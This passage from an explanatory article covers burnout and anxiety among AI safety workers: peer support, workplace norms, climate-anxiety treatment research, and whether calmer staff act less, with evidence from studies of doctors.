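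Another commenter on the forum post, who worked in a different safety-critical industry, described regular meetings where people handling similar problems at different companies compared technical approaches while protecting commercial secrets. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but the commenter felt less alone with difficult problems. AI labs and government testers could try this, though they may have more to keep secret. Other commenters suggested small peer support groups and, for the San Francisco area, sports teams. These ideas are cheap and might reduce loneliness, but the only evidence that they help people working on AI risk is anecdotal.

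Community norms are harder to change. Greenberg thinks people sometimes compete to push themselves hardest, even beyond the point others admire. Boettcher says effective altruists are used to asking how a project could be better, and easily start asking the same about themselves. Managers could praise good work without praising the hours behind it, and take holidays themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces burnout in AI safety.

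### Whether calmer people would do less about the danger

If fear motivates people to prevent a catastrophe, treating that fear might leave fewer people trying. Participants in the ClimateCope trial felt better without a significant change in how much they did about climate change, which is some reassurance. But the trial was so small that it rules out only a large drop in action.

A year after treatment, Lindhe and colleagues interviewed nine participants. One described feeling "a sober concern" instead of "doomsday panic", and another had realised that feeling worse did nothing for the climate. Some had become more active, while others carried on as before. The interviewer had helped create the course and treat the participants, so they may have been reluctant to criticise it.

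A Spanish survey, *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry*, found that worry about the environment, but not anxiety, helped explain why people who took climate change seriously were more willing to act. This suggests that people can lose the anxiety and keep the motivation, but a survey taken at one time can't prove it.

The objection is harder to answer for staff at frontier labs. A frightened employee may resign or challenge her managers, but if therapy calms her, she may stay in a job she believes is harmful. Her employer would benefit from therapy that only made the job bearable. Therapy that asks what she values could just as easily help her leave. A PhD student in technical AI safety credited the CBT Lab with helping them make a "very scary, big but good career decision", though Rethink Wellbeing chose to publish this testimonial.

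### Whether coping leaves the causes in place

Research on doctors suggests that changing the work may help more than teaching people to cope, which doesn't shorten a 90-hour week or turn a three-month fellowship into a permanent job. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined controlled studies of ways to reduce burnout among doctors. They found that organisational changes, such as better schedules and lighter workloads, reduced burnout by about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for programmes aimed at individual doctors.

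Hospitals differ from AI labs, but long hours and urgent deadlines cause strain in both. Individual help still has an advantage, because people can start it without waiting for their employer to change. AISI could test a workplace measure fairly cheaply by guaranteeing testers a week off after each major report and comparing sick leave before and after the policy starts. Testers whose strain comes mainly from fear of the models might benefit less.
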